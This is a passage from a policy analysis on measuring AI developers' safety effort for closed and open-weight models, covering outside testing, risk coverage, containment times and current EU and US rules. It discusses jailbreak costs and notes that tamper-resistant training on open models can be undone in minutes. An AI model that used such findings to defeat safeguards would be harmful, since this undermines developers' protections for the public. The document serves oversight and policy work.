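Outside testers also need some protection from the company they are testing. Under the code, developers may not store or analyse testers' inputs and outputs without permission. Anthropic gives external evaluators access through its API, with settings that prevent storage for eligible evaluators. An open-weight developer can give testers the weights, but has to trust them not to leak the model before release.

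### Which risks developers test for

Coverage measures which risks a developer looked for and in which versions of the model. The European Commission's code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Testing for each risk in both the model as released and an altered version gives eight combinations to record.

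Altered versions matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can make one. The UK AI Security Institute considers the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models to be careful selection of training data and full-access audits, in which testers can modify the model. Closed developers should also report test results for altered versions, because some let customers fine-tune their models, thieves may steal the weights, and a test without safeguards shows what an attacker would gain by defeating them.

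A developer may have a good reason to leave a box empty. The code allows lighter assessment if a model scores no higher than an earlier one its developer has already assessed as safe and nothing else suggests the new model is more dangerous. The developer should then give the reason and name the earlier model, so that outsiders can check the comparison.

A simple count of boxes is easy to manipulate. Ten multiple-choice questions about viruses would fill the same box as a six-month study with biologists. Results also depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, five independent attempts give it a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that allows one attempt can therefore report a much safer-looking result than a developer that allows five, even if their models are equally capable.

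The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) looks at how hard developers tried to bring out what their models can do. It records whether a developer varied the computing power available to a model during tests, giving five-attempt results as an example. A coverage grid should link each filled box to such details.

The European Commission's code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A specialist could tell fairly quickly from these samples whether the questions were trivial or a software fault kept making the model fail. The developer sends the samples to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI models, so outside researchers may never see them.

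Coverage is easier to determine than spending, because many developers publish some test results when they release a model. The review of open-weight models by Paskov and colleagues shows that such a scorecard is practical. The UK AI Security Institute has written an example checklist for summarising how a developer managed the risks of an open release. A checklist for closed models would need most of the same questions.

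### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

The first three families measure the resources a developer puts into safety, while the fourth measures the resources an attacker needs when limited to the access real users have. An attacker targeting a closed model has to attack the hosted service with its classifiers and account checks running, whereas one targeting an open-weight model can download the weights and change them.

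Many attackers could defeat a safeguard with enough time and money, so test results should describe the successful attack that needed the fewest resources. Zhang lists six attributes of an attacker that can be used to describe it, of which technical skill, money and time are probably the most useful. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before they begin testing, much as medical researchers write down their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer whose model fails against a skilled attacker could decide afterwards that the safeguard only needed to stop amateurs.

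The European Commission's code already describes one group of attackers, which it uses for threats to a company's security. The group is roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on an operation. Testers could add a much weaker attacker, such as one programmer with a week and 500 dollars. A safeguard that stops the programmer but not the professional team is still worth having, because there are far more people like the programmer.

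Researchers can measure the cost of jailbreaking a model. FAR.AI estimated it for four closed models, and the estimates differed more than a hundredfold. If testers spend their whole budget without finding a reliable attack, they should report a lower bound, such as "more than 14,000 dollars", rather than an exact cost. Open-weight models usually do much worse. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with dozens of examples.

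This measure is a fair way to compare protection but not effort, since an open-weight developer cannot keep classifiers running on other people's computers. It is fair for protection because a fraud victim suffers the same harm whatever the reason the safeguards failed. A fair comparison also has to measure what each model can do once its safeguards are gone, because a cheap attack on a weak model may matter less than an expensive attack on a very capable one.

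The other outcome is how long a developer takes to contain a problem after release. OpenAI finished restoring the old version of GPT-4o about five days after it began launching an update, but about two days after its staff concluded that the update was faulty. A company that monitored its service badly would look quicker than it was if the time were measured only from when it noticed the fault, so developers should report both intervals.

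The developer of an open-weight model can report separate times for correcting its own service, warning other hosts and publishing a new version. For downloaded copies, the accurate entry is "cannot be contained". Leaving that entry blank, or averaging only the cases that the developer resolved, would hide the main disadvantage of open release.

Companies can manipulate outcome measures by blocking the specific attacks testers use and leaving similar ones open. Regular tests with new attacks reduce this problem. Outcome data are easier to get than spending figures because outsiders can gather much of the data themselves. They can test an open-weight model without its developer's consent, but a closed developer may ban an account that appears to be attacking its service. The code tries to prevent this by barring companies that sign it from retaliating against independent evaluators who follow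 certain rules. These companies also normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings beyond 30 business days after learning of them.

### One closed and one open model

The next table applies the four families to one model from each of the imaginary developers. All the numbers are again invented.

| Measure | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff on the five kinds of work that both do | 80 | 33 |
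| Work before release | 520 staff-weeks | 460 staff-weeks |
| Safety computing before release | $4 million (2% of training compute) | $1.8 million (9% of training compute) |
| Outside testing before release | 4 people for 20 working days, without the weights | 3 people for 25 working days, with the weights |
| Risks tested on the released version | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Risks tested on an altered version | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
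| Cheapest reliable attack | A specialist, 3 weeks, $20,000 | An ordinary programmer, 1 day, $300 |
| Time to contain a fault after discovery | 2 days | Hosts warned in 3 days; downloaded copies cannot be contained |
| Simulated cyberattacks completed without safeguards | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The closed developer has more than twice as many staff on the safety work that both do, but it put only slightly more work into this model. The open developer used a larger share of its computing power on safety and tested altered versions more widely. There is little sign that the open developer neglected safety in general. Its clearest failure was leaving one risk untested, since a basic test would not have required a hosted service or a large budget.

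The closed model is much better protected. Defeating its safeguards costs about 67 times as much money and takes a more skilled attacker. But an attacker who succeeds gets a far more dangerous tool, and the developer has tested the model without its usual safeguards for only two of the four risks. It should test for the other two before relying so heavily on its classifiers.

Suppose the open developer's next model could complete six of the ten simulated attacks, with everything else in its column unchanged. The developer would have worked just as hard on safety, but the release would be much harder to justify, because anyone with 300 dollars could have a capable hacking tool that nobody could take back.

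For a real model, much of the table would be empty. OpenAI's tests of altered versions of gpt-oss covered parts of two of the code's four areas, but the company has not published the study's total cost or how many staff-weeks it took. Other developers' columns would probably have many more gaps, since gpt-oss is the best-documented open release.

### What existing rules require

Governments already require, or encourage, developers to report some of this. The table compares the main provisions for this purpose.

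| Instrument | Staff or spending | Outside testing | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's code | A description of the resources given to evaluators; no set amounts | Normally expected, with some exceptions | Safeguards must suit the way the developer releases the model |
| California's SB 53 | No figures in its rules on safety frameworks, model reports and incidents | A summary of how far outside evaluators were involved | Covers making a model available for others to copy or modify |
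| Future of Life Institute's 2025 sheets | They concentrate on how developers test | Compared with the EU provisions | The same questions for open and closed models |
| EU Digital Services Act | Moderation staff, for the largest platforms | Annual independent audits of the largest platforms | Covers services, not privately run copies |

The European Commission's code comes closest to the first two families. Companies that sign it must ensure that the people responsible for managing serious risks have suitable staff, money, information and computing power, but they don't have to disclose how much. Their reports to the AI Office must describe the access and other resources given to internal and outside evaluators. These descriptions could include staff numbers and days, but they could also be vague. METR (2025) has published a free template with sample wording for companies that follow the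 code, and two developers with very different budgets could adopt the same general sentences about adequate resources.

The public sees even less, because companies publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore collect comparable figures and use them privately to compare developers, while outsiders would still rely on counts of LinkedIn profiles.

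The code mostly treats open release sensibly. Its examples of safeguards include data filtering, gradual access and tools for other companies, and it calls for testing with fine-tuning attacks where a developer relies on safeguards that fine-tuning could remove. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code directs open-weight developers towards work before release and clear documentation, because they find it hard to monitor models after release. The code still calls for some monitoring, and its suggested methods include watching software repositories, public forums and known malware, which a developer can do without seeing anyone's private requests.

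Detailed spending tables would be of little use if nobody had time to check them, and the independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* doubted that the EU had enough supervisory staff. In a statement published with the chapter, they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 developers and warned that a threshold based on computing power could soon cover hundreds of models.

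California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A company could comply by saying that an outside group tested the model for cyber risks, without saying how many days the group spent or what kind of access it had.

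The law covers open release because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for someone else to copy or modify. The definition excludes access given mainly for evaluation, so a developer can give testers the weights without triggering the release report. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That could make published figures more trustworthy, even though the law doesn't require developers to publish them.

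SB 53's thresholds would leave out many open-weight models. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its fuller reporting duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. Even at about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the chip's top speed in a common training format, that is 7.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the training threshold. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, well below the revenue threshold for the fuller duties.

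Its incident reports would not fill the gap in outcome data. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. From 2027 the state will publish annual summaries, but they will be anonymized and combined, so readers cannot use them to compare companies. The EU code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for first reports, depending on the harm. Both sets of deadlines concern reporting, and a company can report a problem promptly but take months to fix it.

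New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian model, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also relies on safety plans and incident reports rather than budgets, so it is unlikely to show how much any developer spends. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor could check staff-weeks or testing days as easily at an open-weight developer as at a closed one, but only if developers had to record them under a common definition.

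The Future of Life Institute's index has the advantage of putting developers side by side. Its 2025 sheet on capability tests covered eight of them, including Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. But Alibaba's entry was Qwen3-Max, which the company offers as a hosted service without publishing the weights, so the entry is a poor basis for judging Alibaba's open releases. An index should therefore record how each model was released as well as which company made it.

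### The European precedent for counting staff

Governments can require companies to publish staff numbers, as the EU does under its Digital Services Act. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report how many people they assign to content moderation, broken down by the EU's official languages. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support, and report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy.

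The breakdown by language is useful because a platform with 5,000 moderators might have almost nobody who can read Estonian, and a single total would hide this. Separate rows for data filtering, capability tests and service-side work would likewise reveal gaps that an AI developer's total would hide. The reporting rules also make companies publish some information about quality, which discourages them from hiring untrained people just to raise the total.

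The figures still need careful reading. If a platform has 600 moderators and 100 of them work in both German and French, its language rows may add up to 700. Headcounts may also differ because a platform uses contractors for part of the year or relies more on software. Platforms first reported in their own formats, and the European Commission later introduced common templates to make the reports easier to compare. A law on AI safety spending would probably need a template from the start.

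Moderation is also only one part of AI safety, and the part that depends most on hosting. The precedent supports mandatory reporting by category, but for AI developers the categories would have to include safety work done before release.

### Why no single ratio is enough

A single ratio would be convenient for journalists and investors, but calculating one would mean either counting "not applicable" as zero or leaving the row out. Neither option works for every purpose, because a zero penalises the open developer and leaving the row out ignores a real loss of protection.

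Combining effort and outcomes into one weighted score still leaves the difficulty of choosing the weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the closed model scores 60 out of 100 for effort and 80 for outcomes, while the open model scores 80 and 30. If effort and outcomes count equally, the closed model scores higher, by 70 to 55. If effort makes up four fifths of the score, the open model scores higher, by 70 to 64. The right weights depend on what the reader wants to know, so no calculation can determine them.

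Ratios also create bad incentives. Judging a company on its safety share of spending would penalise it for making its classifiers much cheaper, as Anthropic did. The European Commission's code is better on this point because it states that more efficient methods deserve recognition and wider use if they achieve equal or better safety. A company judged only on outcomes might concentrate on known attacks and neglect research that takes five years to produce results, and one judged on published safety papers could simply publish more of them.

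Someone who suspects a developer of neglect should look mainly at its work before release and the risks it tested, because both kinds of developer control these. A government deciding whether a particular release is dangerous needs to know how much it costs to defeat the safeguards and what the model can do without them. Spending by function is most useful for following one developer over several years. If its capability-test team shrinks from 16 people to 5 while its models become more dangerous, outsiders have a good reason to ask why, whatever share of its overall spending goes to safety.
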